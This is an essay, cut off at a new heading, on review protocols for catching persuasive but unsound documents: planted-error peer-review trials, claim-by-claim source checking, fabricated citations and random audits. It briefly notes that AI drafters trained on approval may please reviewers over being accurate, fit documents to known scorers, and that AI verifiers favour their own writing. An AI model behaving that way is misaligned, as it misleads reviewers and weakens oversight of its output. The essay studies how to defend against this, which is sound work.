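# Review protocols that resist persuasive but unsound documents

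## What the reviewer must catch, and how much ordinary review misses

A review protocol is a set of rules for deciding how far to trust a document. It specifies who reads the document, what they check, what they get to see, and what happens to their verdict. Scientific journals follow one when they send a paper to outside experts before publishing it (peer review). Funders have protocols for proposals, audit offices for accounts, and regulators for companies' arguments about the safety of their products. In each case, the reviewer can't redo the work and has to judge it mostly from what its author chose to write down.

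An *unsound document* is one whose evidence and reasoning do not support its conclusion, whether or not anyone meant to deceive. Many unsound documents read well. The *drafter*, the person or AI system that writes the document, gains from a high score and so has a strong incentive to make it read well. The *reviewer*, who scores the document or decides whether to accept it, has limited time to check it. AI systems make the problem worse because fluent, orderly, fully referenced prose used to take effort and now takes almost none, and because developers train these systems partly on human approval, which may reward pleasing a reviewer over being right.

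### A short report with five flaws

In this invented example, a town council has tried out a computer program that tutors children in reading, and the project office wants money to extend it. Here is the office's two-page report, cut down to the sentences that matter.

> *Reading tutor pilot: final report.* Pupils at six primary schools used the tutor for one term. Earlier research is encouraging. Hallam and Ortiz (2021) found that programs of this type double reading speed, and the national evaluation of 2022 found that they produce lasting gains. Our own results agree. Children whose parents signed them up for the tutor gained 9 points on the reading-speed test, while their classmates gained 4. Attendance at the six schools also rose during the term, which shows that the tutor makes children keener on school. We recommend that the council extend the tutor to all 60 of its schools.

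A *flaw* is a defect that weakens or defeats the conclusion, and this report has five. The paper attributed to Hallam and Ortiz does not exist. The national evaluation does exist (in the world of the example), but it found that the gains had faded by the end of the school year, and the drafter misreported this. The method is faulty because parents who sign a child up for extra reading probably also read with that child at home, so the two groups might have diverged even without a tutor. The sentence about attendance is an invalid inference because attendance in these schools rises every spring, when the flu season ends. Finally, the project office left out the results of a comprehension test it had run, on which the tutored children did worse than their classmates.

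A sharp reviewer could catch the faulty method and the bad inference from the two pages alone, because they contain everything needed to see both errors. To catch the false source, the reviewer has to do a library search, and to catch the misreported one, they have to read the evaluation itself. The omitted comprehension test is the hardest to catch. Leaving it out makes no sentence in the report false, so the reviewer has nothing to look up and must either think, unprompted, about what a reading project would normally measure or check the project's own records.

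### Why a review needs two rates

The *detection rate* is the share of flaws, or of unsound documents, that a review finds. These two shares can differ widely, so a detection rate means little unless the reader knows which one it measures. The *false alarm rate* is the share of sound claims, or of sound documents, that a review wrongly marks as flawed.

Suppose 100 reports come in, of which 20 are unsound, and three reviewers each read all of them.

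| Reviewer | Rejects, of 20 unsound | Rejects, of 80 sound | Accepts | Unsound among the accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 16 (80%) | 40 (50%) | 44 | 4 (9%) |
| Moderate | 12 (60%) | 4 (5%) | 84 | 8 (10%) |
| Rejects everything | 20 (100%) | 80 (100%) | 0 | none |

The strict reviewer catches more unsound reports than the moderate one, and the reviewer who rejects everything catches them all. But the strict and moderate reviewers accept sets of reports with about the same proportion of unsound ones, and the strict reviewer rejects 36 more sound reports. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm accepting an unsound report does, and judging it requires both the detection rate and the rate of rejecting sound reports.

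The mix of documents submitted also affects how many of the accepted ones are unsound. Suppose easier drafting raises the number of unsound reports from 20 in 100 to 60, while the moderate reviewer's two rates stay the same. That reviewer now accepts 38 sound reports and 24 unsound ones, so the unsound share of accepted reports rises from 10% to 39%.

### Planting errors and counting what comes back

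Measuring reviewers' detection rate requires knowing in advance which errors a paper contains. Researchers who study peer review therefore insert errors into a paper, send it out for review, and count how many the reviewers report.

The *BMJ*, a general medical journal, ran a large test of this type on its own reviewers. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) took three published reports of randomised controlled trials (experiments that assign participants to treatments by chance). They removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and inserted nine major and five minor errors in each. Everyone reviewed the first paper. One group then attended a full-day workshop on appraising trials, a second received a self-taught package on the same material, and a control group got no training. The second paper went out two to three months after the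 training, and the third about six months after that.

*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), a later analysis of the same trial, which randomised 607 reviewers, reported that the average reviewer found 2.58 of the nine major errors at baseline, or 29%. The averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0. Reviewers differed considerably. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on predatory publishing that discusses the trial, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the baseline count, so it was not unusual for a reviewer to find as many as four or five errors, or as few as one or none.

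If anything, these numbers overstate how many errors ordinary reviewers catch. Schroter and colleagues assessed 1,256 reviewers, of whom 48% agreed to take part, and those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it on average than those who stayed (2.11 against 2.67).

Two tests from 1998 had similar results. Spencer (2013) reports in *The problem with peer review in scientific publishing*, a medical student's essay, that the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent 203 reviewers a fictitious manuscript with ten major errors, and most of them missed two thirds of the errors. Godlee and colleagues inserted eight areas of weakness into a paper that a general medical journal had accepted, then sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned reviews commented on an average of two. Some reviewers signed their reports, some knew who the authors were, and one group did not know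 it was in a study, but no group did significantly better than another. Across three tests with different papers and errors, reviewers therefore detected somewhere between a quarter and a third of the flaws.

In all three *BMJ* papers, the error reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, which means that patients were not assigned by chance. Over 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted it. Schroter and colleagues say that editors should least expect reviewers to catch errors concerning the context of the study. This fits the tutor report fairly well. Biased randomisation closely resembles the error of comparing volunteers with everyone else, because it is visible in the paper and anyone trained in trials has learned to look for it. Catching an error of context probably takes some knowledge that the paper does not supply.

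Reviewers can miss errors even when the evidence is on the page. The NHS's *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* mentions a test in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report. Many of these could be found without outside knowledge, such as a percentage that no whole number of patients out of 200 could produce, or a difference that didn't match the two figures on either side of it. A reader could have found them with a calculator, but very few people use one while reading.

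### What a day of training adds

Reviewers miss two thirds of the serious errors, and training them helped only slightly in the *BMJ* trial. On the paper that followed the training, the self-taught group found an average of 3.14 major errors and the workshop group 2.96, against 2.13 in the control group, a gain of about one error in nine. On the third paper the counts were 3.37 and 3.18 against 2.71, and the differences were no longer significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for each reviewer's starting level and the number of comparisons. They concluded that they could not recommend the training. Of the workshop participants who gave an opinion, 81% had expected their reviews to improve.

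Perhaps half an error in nine of the gain from training survived six months later, so the usual summary, that the gain had gone, may be slightly too strong. The trained groups found slightly more errors in the third paper than in the second, but the gap narrowed because the control group rose from 2.13 to 2.71. That rise is hard to interpret, since the papers were different and some reviewers had left by then, though practice may have given the untrained reviewers some of what the course gave the trained ones. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a systematic review published in 2023, puts the benefit at 0.55 of an error (3.25 against 2.7 out of nine, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 0.90). The figure comes from a single trial with 418 reviewers, which looks very much like the third *BMJ* paper with the two trained groups pooled.

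Later attempts to improve review have not done much better. Cochrane found ten randomised trials of reviewer training, most of them small, and judged that training may lead to little or no improvement in the quality of review, with low confidence in most of the evidence. An earlier meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled training, mentoring and feedback from editors and likewise found no effect on the quality of review reports. It also found that the *BMJ* reviewers spent about 117 minutes per paper with training and 108 without. That is more time than most internal reports will ever get, yet the reviewers caught roughly a third of the major errors.

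The evidence covers only short courses. Schroter and colleagues cite earlier observational work that linked extended training in epidemiology and statistics with better reviewing. A year of study may therefore improve reviewing even though a day does not, but staffing a review desk that way would be slow.

### The reviewer who stops at three

All of these figures rest on the assumption that reviewers list every error they notice. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford who was once an unwitting subject of such a study, thinks this is false. She received a *BMJ* paper with eight planted errors, replied that it would never be publishable, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. They never asked. In her letter to *Times Higher Education*, she supposes that many reviewers would likewise write just enough to get the paper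 rejected before returning to their own work. A researcher counting errors would record that she missed five of the eight, even though she had given the editors all they needed to decide whether to publish.

The *BMJ* data give her some support. After the second paper, 76% of the control group recommended rejection, having listed on average only 2.13 of the nine major errors. The same reviews therefore give a detection rate of 24% if we count the errors listed, and 76% if we count the recommendations to reject. Schroter and colleagues concede that some reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough errors to reject the paper.

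But early stopping can't fully explain the short lists. Reviewers who did not reject the paper had no reason to stop early, yet they found fewer errors than those who rejected it. They missed most of the errors, and for each paper fewer than 40% of them noticed the biased randomisation. At baseline, 30% of the reviewers who stayed in the trial and 42% of those who later left it did not recommend rejecting a paper with nine major errors.

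Reviewers who report more errors also tend to get higher ratings from editors. Callaham and colleagues followed 395 reviewers at one journal for three and a half years and compared the editors' ratings of their reviews with the number of flaws that 124 of them reported in a fictitious manuscript. The correlation was 0.53, and highly rated reviewers reported twice as many flaws as poorly rated ones, though editors may simply like long lists of flaws. How often a reviewer recommended acceptance was a poor predictor of both the ratings and the number of flaws reported.

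So the counts can fairly be read as a minimum for what reviewers notice, and the reviewers who let the paper through probably didn't notice much more than the counts show.

### What the counts leave open

The biggest gap is the false alarm rate, which the *BMJ* trial couldn't measure because every paper in it deserved rejection. A reviewer who rejected everything would have had a perfect document-level score. On the third paper, the trained groups' lead in errors found had narrowed and was no longer statistically significant after adjustment, yet the self-taught group still rejected more often than the control group, 91% against 74%. Training may have improved those reviewers' judgement about which errors are fatal, or it may just have made them harsher. Schroter and colleagues could have distinguished between these explanations if one of the three papers had been sound.

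Stings on whole journals have the same gap. In *Spoof research paper is accepted by 157 journals*, Hawkes describes how the journalist John Bohannon sent versions of one paper, full of easily detectable flaws, to 304 open-access journals. More than half accepted it. The result is damning for those journals, some of which may have cared more about the author's fee than about the science, but it doesn't show how the stricter journals treat honest work.

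A 1982 experiment comes closer to a count of false alarms. Two researchers resubmitted twelve papers to the psychology journals that had recently published them, using invented authors and affiliations. As Spencer tells it, three were recognised as duplicates, and eight of the other nine were rejected because of their methods. Either the second round of reviewers raised eight false alarms out of nine, or the first round had let eight unsound papers through, and the experiment doesn't show which. Nine papers is also a very small sample, and the invented affiliations were obscure, which may have made reviewers less favourable.

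A second limit is the number of flaws per document. If a reviewer had an independent 29% chance of noticing each flaw, they would notice at least one of nine 95% of the time, at least one of three 64% of the time, and a single flaw 29% of the time. Real reviewers don't fit this model exactly, since some miss nearly everything and noticing a flaw is not the same as seeing that it is fatal, but it is clear enough that a document with fewer flaws is more likely to get through. The 76% who rejected the second *BMJ* paper were judging a document with nine major errors. A persuasive document with only one is a much harder test, and the detection rate for individual flaws is the relevant figure there.

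The reviewers' limits presumably carry over to documents that AI systems draft, since the reviewers are still people with two hours. The flaws carry over less well. All 14 errors in each *BMJ* paper were errors of method, so the trial gives no figure for invented or misreported sources. The *Annals* manuscript did contain fabricated references, but the researchers classed them as minor errors. That ranking looks odd now that a drafting system can cite a plausible but nonexistent source on an otherwise competent page. The researchers also didn't try to hide the errors they planted, whereas a drafter who gains from a high score will word the document to hide its weak spots, and may know that reviewers are easier on a paper with a positive result. Ordinary review probably does worse against such a drafter, though none of these trials tested that.

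### Six ways to change the review

Asking reviewers to read more carefully, or training them for a day to do so, does little to improve review. The six protocols in the table instead change what the reviewer compares the document with, who argues against it, what the reviewer can see, or what the reviewer and drafter are held accountable for afterwards.

| Protocol | What it does | Flaws it aims at | What it relies on |
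|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims against sources | Splits the document into single claims and compares each with the source it cites | Invented and misreported sources | Good sources, and a sound whole wherever the parts are true |
| Auditing a random few in depth | Picks documents by lot and goes back to their data, code or raw records | Omitted results, faulty methods | Surviving records, and drafters who fear the draw |
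| Appointing an opponent | Assigns a person or AI system to argue the case against the document | Invalid inferences, faulty methods, omissions | An able opponent, and a reviewer who can tell which side is right |
| Hiding style, author and result | Removes or evens out wording, length, layout, names or findings before scoring | Any flaw that polish or reputation covers up | The reviewer's own judgement, once the distractions are gone |
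| Keeping the drafter away from the scoring | Denies the drafter any part in choosing, instructing or learning from the scorers | Flaws that a drafter has fitted to a known scorer | A real separation between the two |
| Scoring by later outcomes | Records what documents and reviewers predicted and marks them when the facts come in | Any flaw that makes the conclusion turn out false | An outcome that arrives in time and that someone can measure |

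## Checking each claim against its source

Claim-level verification is based on the view that a reviewer should judge claims rather than prose. The reviewer splits the document into single statements and compares each one with the support the drafter has offered for it, such as a paper, a court judgment or a table of results. A confident tone has very little influence once the statements are in a list. For example, the reviewer reads the 2022 national evaluation to see whether the tutor report's line about it is a fair account.

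The best argument for working this way is that it replaces one hard question with many easier ones. Sensible people could argue for a long time about whether the tutor deserves more money, but they are much less likely to argue about whether the evaluation found lasting gains. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) collected 28 studies in which researchers had looked up the references in medical papers. Five of those studies reported how far two raters agreed, and the average kappa was 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the five gave a separate figure for minor errors, which was only 0.26. So people seem to agree fairly well on whether a source contradicts a claim, and much less on whether the claim slightly misrepresents the source.

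Under this protocol, the reviewer trusts the sources instead of the drafter. This is an improvement only if the sources are good, because an accurate report of a bad paper will still pass the check.

### From a report to a checklist

The reviewer first lists every checkable statement, one to a line, with enough context that each makes sense alone. The tutor report has about half a dozen. The reviewer then ranks the statements by asking, for each one, whether the recommendation would still hold if it were false. The comparison of 9 points with 4 ranks first, because without it the project office has no result of its own. The national evaluation comes next, since a council about to pay for 60 schools presumably cares whether the gains last. The Hallam and Ortiz claim matters less, and the attendance claim matters least.

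Ranking makes the procedure feasible. The *BMJ* reviewers spent a little under two hours on a paper. If it takes ten minutes to find a source and read the relevant part, checking 50 references takes more than eight hours. A reviewer with two hours can check only about a dozen, so those should be the highest-ranked ones.

The reviewer then works down the list and puts three questions to each line:

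1. Does the source exist? A library search settles this in a minute or two. The paper by Hallam and Ortiz fails.
2. Does the source contain the claim? Here the reviewer has to open it and read. The national evaluation exists, but it found that the gains had faded, so the claim of lasting gains fails.
3. Does the source support the use that the document makes of it? Attendance records would confirm that attendance rose. They would not confirm that the tutor made children keener on school, because attendance rises every spring.

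The top-ranked line also fails on how it uses its evidence. The figures of 9 and 4 might match the test records exactly and still be no evidence of the tutor's effect, because parents chose which children used it. A reviewer who asks only whether sources exist and contain the claims will get through the list quickly and pass both this comparison and the line about attendance. Judging how evidence is used takes knowledge of the subject, so this step is something like ordinary review, except that the reviewer examines one inference at a time with the evidence open beside it.

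*Citation integrity in the AI era* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for medical publishing, raising concerns about "contextually unsupported" citations as well as fabricated ones. Neither kind of check would reveal that the project office left out the comprehension test, since no line on the list mentions it. A later section considers whether a document can be wrong when all of its lines are right.

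### Letting a machine do the splitting

Writing out claims by hand is tedious, and automated fact-checkers commonly use a language model to do it. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement. One model, the decomposer, breaks a passage into subclaims. Another, the verifier, marks each subclaim true or false, often after fetching relevant text from a database. The system accepts the passage only if every subclaim is marked true.

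The usefulness of the check depends heavily on how finely the decomposer splits each claim. Lu and colleagues measure this as atomicity, the base-2 logarithm of the number of single facts in a subclaim. A subclaim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, two facts give 1, and four give 2. A decomposer can also split a single fact, with odd results. "The String is a collection of poetry" becomes "String exists", "String is a collection" and "The collection is composed of poetry". The verifier can approve the first two fragments without confirming much about the book.

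Lu and colleagues found that the best size for a subclaim depends on the verifier, although most hand-written instructions for decomposers aim for exactly one fact per subclaim. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model working from retrieved passages was most confident with two facts together. Lu and colleagues therefore trained a small extra model to decide whether to split each subclaim again, and rewarded it when a split raised the verifier's confidence. This improved accuracy over existing ways of splitting by an average of 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1.

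Training used confidence as a proxy for accuracy because nobody had labelled the new fragments true or false. The two had a high correlation in the tests, 0.88, but one would expect them to diverge on persuasive falsehoods. The verifiers were small models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the figures probably don't apply to the systems that a review office would use now, though the mismatch between splitter and checker might still occur.

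Requiring every subclaim to pass can make a verifier reject sound passages. Suppose the verifier wrongly fails 2% of sound subclaims, and that these mistakes are independent. It will then reject a sound passage 18% of the time if the decomposer splits the passage into ten subclaims, and 45% of the time if there are thirty. Relaxing the rule to, say, nine passes in ten would let a drafter hide one false claim among many trivial true ones.

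Splitting a document into claims can also remove the flaw that the reviewer is looking for. A decomposer might split the tutor report's sentence about attendance into "Attendance at the six schools rose during the term" and "The tutor makes children keener on school". This drops the words "which shows that", which contained the mistake. A decomposer can drop qualifiers just as easily. "Children whose parents signed them up for the tutor gained 9 points" might become "Children who used the tutor gained 9 points", which loses the best clue on the page. Somebody should therefore check the list of claims against the document before checking it against the sources.

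### Reading the source, or reading about it

If one AI system can split the document, another could read the sources and report what it found to the reviewer. This would save a lot of time, but an experiment by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, suggests it might have drawbacks.

Researchers took three news articles about the conservation of threatened animals and had a language model extract five facts from each, such as where the study took place and what it mainly found. All of the model's answers were right, so the researchers had it write a "plausible but incorrect" version of each, then edited these to match the right ones in format and detail. They recruited 162 members of the public in the United States. Each participant judged 15 answers, of which on average 30% were wrong, using one of three kinds of help. A third of the participants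 had the full article. Another third saw the three paragraphs ranked closest to the answer by a standard search formula that scores shared words. The rest read an explanation written by an AI system.

| What the participant saw | Seconds per judgement | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted, of 30 | Right answers rejected, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 8 | about 6 |
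| Retrieved passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 6 | about 11 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 18 | about 1 |

Irons and colleagues report the averages in the first three columns of figures, and the times are for correct judgements only. The last two columns are calculated from those averages, assuming that exactly 30 of every 100 answers were wrong.

The three groups had similar overall accuracy, and the differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The groups differed much more in the last two columns. People with the full text caught about 74% of the wrong answers, people with passages about 81%, and people with the AI explanation about 40%. Irons and colleagues tested accuracy on the wrong answers separately and found that the explanation group did significantly worse than each of the other two.

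Overall accuracy hides this because most of the answers were right, so someone who accepts nearly everything will judge most answers correctly despite missing many of the wrong ones. The effect would be stronger if fewer answers were wrong. Suppose only 10 answers in 100 were wrong, and each group kept its own rates of catching wrong answers and rejecting right ones. The group with the AI explanation would then have the highest accuracy, at 92%, against 89% for full text and 84% for passages, while still accepting six in ten wrong answers. A reviewer who accepted every answer without reading it would score 90%. An office that chose its checking tool by overall accuracy could easily pick the worst one for catching errors.

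The participants didn't notice a difference. Their confidence in their own judgements and their trust in the help they had received were the same in all three groups. But the explanation raised their trust in the AI system that had produced the answers, which they rated 5.4 out of 7, against 4.1 with the full text and 4.3 with passages.

However, the researchers instructed the explaining model to "justify why this answer is appropriate", whether or not the answer was right, while describing it to participants as a different AI that would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct. The model occasionally explained why the answer was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations. An AI instructed to look for errors would presumably have misled people less. But the set-up is a good model of a document whose drafter attaches a fluent justification to every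 claim, which AI drafters can do easily.

An earlier experiment suggests that the slanted instruction was only part of the problem. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2024) compared 80 crowdworkers who checked claims using either a model's verdicts and explanations or a search engine. People using the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they followed wrong explanations too often. Having the model argue both for and against each claim reduced this over-reliance but did not significantly outperform search alone. Giving people both explanations and search results was no better than giving them only search results, which is evidence against the compromise of showing reviewers the AI's opinion beside the source.

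In the CSIRO experiment, the gap between full text and explanation came from the harder questions. The form of help made no detectable difference to accuracy when the answer was a place name or a piece of equipment. It mattered for lists and summaries, such as the main finding of a study, and claims in reports are more often of that type. People also seemed slightly less accurate on these questions with retrieved passages than with the full text, though the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Irons and colleagues suspect that people rejected an answer when three paragraphs were not enough to settle it. A reviewer can start with the passages and open the full source whenever they don't settle the matter, which keeps much of the speed and should clear most of the false alarms.

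It is unclear how far these findings apply to professional reviewers. The participants were paid and had no stake in the answers, the articles were short and written for the public, and the passage and explanation groups couldn't see the full text. Experts with a stake in the answer might be better at resisting a persuasive explanation, but their sources would be longer, which would give them more reason to skip reading them in full.

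An AI system may also be too lenient when it checks a document drafted by the same type of system. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes a re-test of 50 known quirks of language models on 20 models released from mid-2024 onwards. Nearly half of the quirks had mostly gone, but the models' preference for their own writing over writing by people and by other models had grown stronger. The analysis was a blog post without peer review, so it is weak evidence. But it is consistent with the experiments, which suggest that AI is most useful for finding the passage and that a person should decide whether the passage supports the claim.

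### Sources that exist but don't contain the claim

Medical authors often misreport their sources, and did so long before anyone drafted papers with AI. *Quotation Inaccuracy in Medicine*, Baethge and Jergas's 2025 update of their earlier meta-analysis, pooled 46 studies that had checked a total of 32,074 quotations. ("Quotation" here means any statement that a paper attributes to a source, word for word or not.) An estimated 16.9% of quotations were incorrect (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%). Major errors, where the source did not support the claim at all, made up 8.0% of all quotations. Minor errors, which were too small to contradict the source, made up 7.8%.

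Their 2015 estimate was higher, at 25.4% for all errors and 11.9% for major ones. Baethge and Jergas found no trend over the last decade, so the fall since then probably comes from the mix of studies. In the 2015 set, the share of major errors ranged from 2.2% to 55% across studies. Some of that variation must reflect real differences between fields and journals, and some comes from raters disagreeing about what counts as an error. Jergas and Baethge describe one such judgment from their own earlier work. If a paper states that psychiatrists have long debated a topic and cites two contributions to the debate, a strict reader would want a source showing that the debate has been long, but they did not count this as an error.

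Individual papers can be misrepresented much more often than average. Researchers examined 150 citations of one article on hand surgery and found that 53 seriously misrepresented it. Presumably many of the people citing it had only read about it in other papers.

At a rate of 8%, a paper with 50 references would contain about four serious misreports. Jergas and Baethge recommend that editors and reviewers spot-check references. If errors were independent, ten references picked at random would include at least one serious misreport about 57% of the time. Checking the ten that matter most to the conclusion should be more useful, unless the drafter took particular care with those ten.

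### Sources that don't exist

Wholly invented references are the flaw that people now associate with AI, and the easiest to count. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz et al., 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, describes an automated audit of 2,471,758 biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. For each reference with an identifier from PubMed, the main index of medical papers, a program compared the title in the reference with the title PubMed listed under that identifier. When the titles didn't match, a series of filters, including a language model, removed references whose titles were only garbled or abbreviated. The program then searched four large databases for the remaining titles and counted a reference as fabricated if none of the databases contained its title.

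The program found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers who checked 500 entries without knowing the program's verdicts put its precision at 91%, so roughly one flag in eleven was a false alarm.

The rate of hallucinated citations began to climb in mid-2024. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* explains that papers usually take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so text from the first popular chatbots would have reached journals around then. The researchers don't rule out other causes, such as changes in indexing or more output from paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research. The rate was 57% higher in review articles, a concern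 because the people who write clinical guidelines rely on reviews.

According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the papers with fabricated references by the time of the audit. In one of these papers, 18 of 30 references were fake.

These counts are probably far too low. The team measured how many of the program's flags were right, but not how many fabrications it missed, and the design makes misses likely. The audit left out the 23% of references that had no PubMed identifier. Since a paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, an invented reference could be counted only if it carried one that belonged to something else. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in papers from three preprint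 servers and the same biomedical archive, and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references were invented in 2025 alone. That is 36 times what the *Lancet* team found in more than three years. Preprints explain some of the gap, since nobody has reviewed them, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

*Fake references are not only a medical problem* (Business News This Week, 2026) announces the *Lancet* team's second audit, which covered 500,000 papers in science, engineering and computing. Among 21.6 million references with a digital identifier, the program classified 1,135 as fabricated, in 619 papers. Two experts confirmed 85.8% of a random sample of 400 flags. The share of affected papers rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in early 2026. Twenty-seven papers had five or more fabricated references each, and together they held over a third of the total. Topaz argues that editors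 should not treat such a paper like one with a single bad reference. This seems right, because one invented reference may have come from careless use of a chatbot, whereas five suggest that the drafter never consulted the literature.

Invented references are still much rarer than misreported ones. The *Lancet* count comes to one invented reference in 24,000, or about one in 7,000 at the rate of early 2026, while about one quotation in twelve seriously misrepresents its source. The gap would remain large even if the count missed many invented references. A program can check that every reference in a bibliography exists before the paper reaches a reviewer. Every review office ought to run this check because it takes little effort, but it removes only a small part of the problem.

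Invented references may become rarer relative to real ones that are misreported. The re-test that UA.News describes found that the newest models almost never invent references, but a preprint from the *Lancet* team reports that 26 language models fabricated 55% of the medical references they were asked for. A mixture of older and newer models could explain both results, and Topaz points out that many people still use older models. If models stop inventing references, reviewers will lose one of their handiest warning signs, but a drafting system that cites only real papers can still misreport them.

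### Two governments and their footnotes

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report by the consultancy Deloitte on automated penalties in the country's welfare system. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in it. Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* reports that these included citations of academic papers that don't exist and an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The revised version removed them and disclosed the use of a language model. Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The whole contract was worth A$440,000 (US$290,000), which some outlets have mistakenly given as the amount of the refund.

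Rudge found the errors without a checklist, when he came across a book that the report attributed to a colleague, Lisa Burton Crawford. The title was outside her field, he had never heard of it, and it "sounded preposterous". A reader from another discipline would have had no reason to question it. Searching for each title would have caught the book regardless of the reader's field, and would have taken a junior official perhaps a day.

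The department said that the substance of the report stood and that its recommendations had not changed. If so, the recommendations had not depended on the false references. Rudge said the report used his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy", cited but not read. A reviewer who ranked the claims by how much the conclusion needed them might well have put those references near the bottom and not reached them. But Rudge thought the court quotation was the more serious error, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law.

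South Africa's government took the more drastic step of withdrawing its AI policy after trouble with the references. The two responses reflect different views of a false reference. It can be treated as a local defect to cut out and replace, or as evidence about how the drafters worked, in which case every other claim needs checking before anyone relies on the document. The second view seems better supported when there are many false references, since drafters who didn't open many of their sources probably didn't open some of the others either.

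### What it costs to check everything

For a long time, many sponsors of clinical trials had every value in the trial database checked against its source. In this procedure, called source data verification, a monitor working for the sponsor visits the hospital and compares the values with the patients' own records. Estimates put the cost at 25% to 40% of the cost of the whole trial. The upper end deserves some caution because the estimates are unaudited and depend on figures from companies that pay for monitoring and would like to spend less on it.

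Whether checking every value is worth the money depends on which errors it would catch. A wrong date for a routine visit does no harm, but a wrong entry for a death could change the trial's result. In targeted checking, monitors therefore verify every value that bears on the main outcome or on patients' safety, and only a sample of the rest. A reviewer likewise ranks the claims in a report by how much an error would matter.

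Checking a report's claims against their sources is probably better value than the expense of full checking in clinical trials suggests. Hospital staff who copy a blood pressure into a database gain nothing by getting it wrong, whereas a drafter can gain a higher score by misreporting a source. Serious misreports also appear in 8% of medical quotations, about 18 times the rate of errors of any size in the trial data, so each check is far more likely to find an error. Each check also takes longer, and a later section compares the protocols by the hours they require.

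### Proofs that a machine has checked

Mathematics has the most extreme version of claim-level verification. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic, regardless of style. Splitting a prose report into claims tends to lose the inferences between them, but a formal proof includes every inference as a step for the kernel to check. If all the steps pass, the theorem follows from its assumptions.

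Lean's kernel can't check whether the formal theorem means the same as the sentence in the paper. Lean's natural numbers start at zero, so subtraction on them stops at zero, and 3 − 5 is 0. A drafter could state that *a* − *b* is never less than zero for these numbers, and the kernel would correctly accept a proof of it. A reader who took the statement as ordinary arithmetic would believe something false.

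A theorem can also be empty. Suppose the text states that every network with certain safety properties resists a certain attack, but the formal definitions of those properties contradict one another. No network can satisfy them all, so the theorem is trivially true and tells us nothing about any actual network. Its proof will still be short and valid. The drafter may also have assumed the hard part instead of proving it. Lean can list the axioms a proof depends on, which exposes an assumption declared as an axiom, but a reviewer has to read the theorem to find an assumption written into it as a condition.

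As with the national evaluation, the reviewer therefore has to check whether the cited source contains the claim, but here the source is a formal statement. The reviewer needs to know both the mathematics and the formal language, and to read the definitions as well as the theorem. This is still much less work than reading the whole proof, since a proof of two hundred pages may rest on a page or two of definitions.

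## Auditing a random few documents in depth

Checking claims against sources would not uncover the tutor project's missing comprehension test, but an auditor who visited the six schools and asked for every test the children had sat would probably find it in a morning. This is a *deep audit*, a re-examination of the underlying data, code or raw records. No review office can afford one for every report. Supporters of random auditing say an office should deeply audit a few documents, chosen at random, and give the rest a lighter review.

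Random in-depth audits are useful because drafters can work out what a uniform light check covers and put their flaws somewhere else. Village officials in Indonesia seem to have done this with the accounts for their new roads. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared what villages reported spending with an independent estimate of what the roads had cost. In villages that expected no special audit, the reported prices were almost exactly right, and practically all the missing money was hidden in inflated quantities. Anyone can check the price of gravel with a supplier, but checking how much gravel is in a road requires digging it up.

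### What a small sample catches

Suppose an office receives *N* documents, of which *k* are unsound, and audits *n* of them at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one unsound document is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible samples that miss every unsound document. With 100 documents, five of them unsound, and ten audits, the fraction is 58%, so the office has a 42% chance of drawing at least one. If an audit recognises only 80% of the unsound documents it covers, the chance of catching one falls to about 35%. To have a 90% chance of drawing one, the office would need 37 audits.

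Ten audits have a 42% chance of drawing at least one of the five unsound documents, but on average they draw only 0.5 of the five, and the other 4.5 go through. An office that audits a tenth of its documents will catch, on average, at most a tenth of the unsound ones, so random auditing is a poor way to filter them out. It works better for detecting whether unsound documents are common. If 20 of the 100 documents were unsound, ten audits would draw at least one about 90% of the time, so an office that keeps finding none can be fairly confident that fewer than that are unsound.

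### When cheating stops paying

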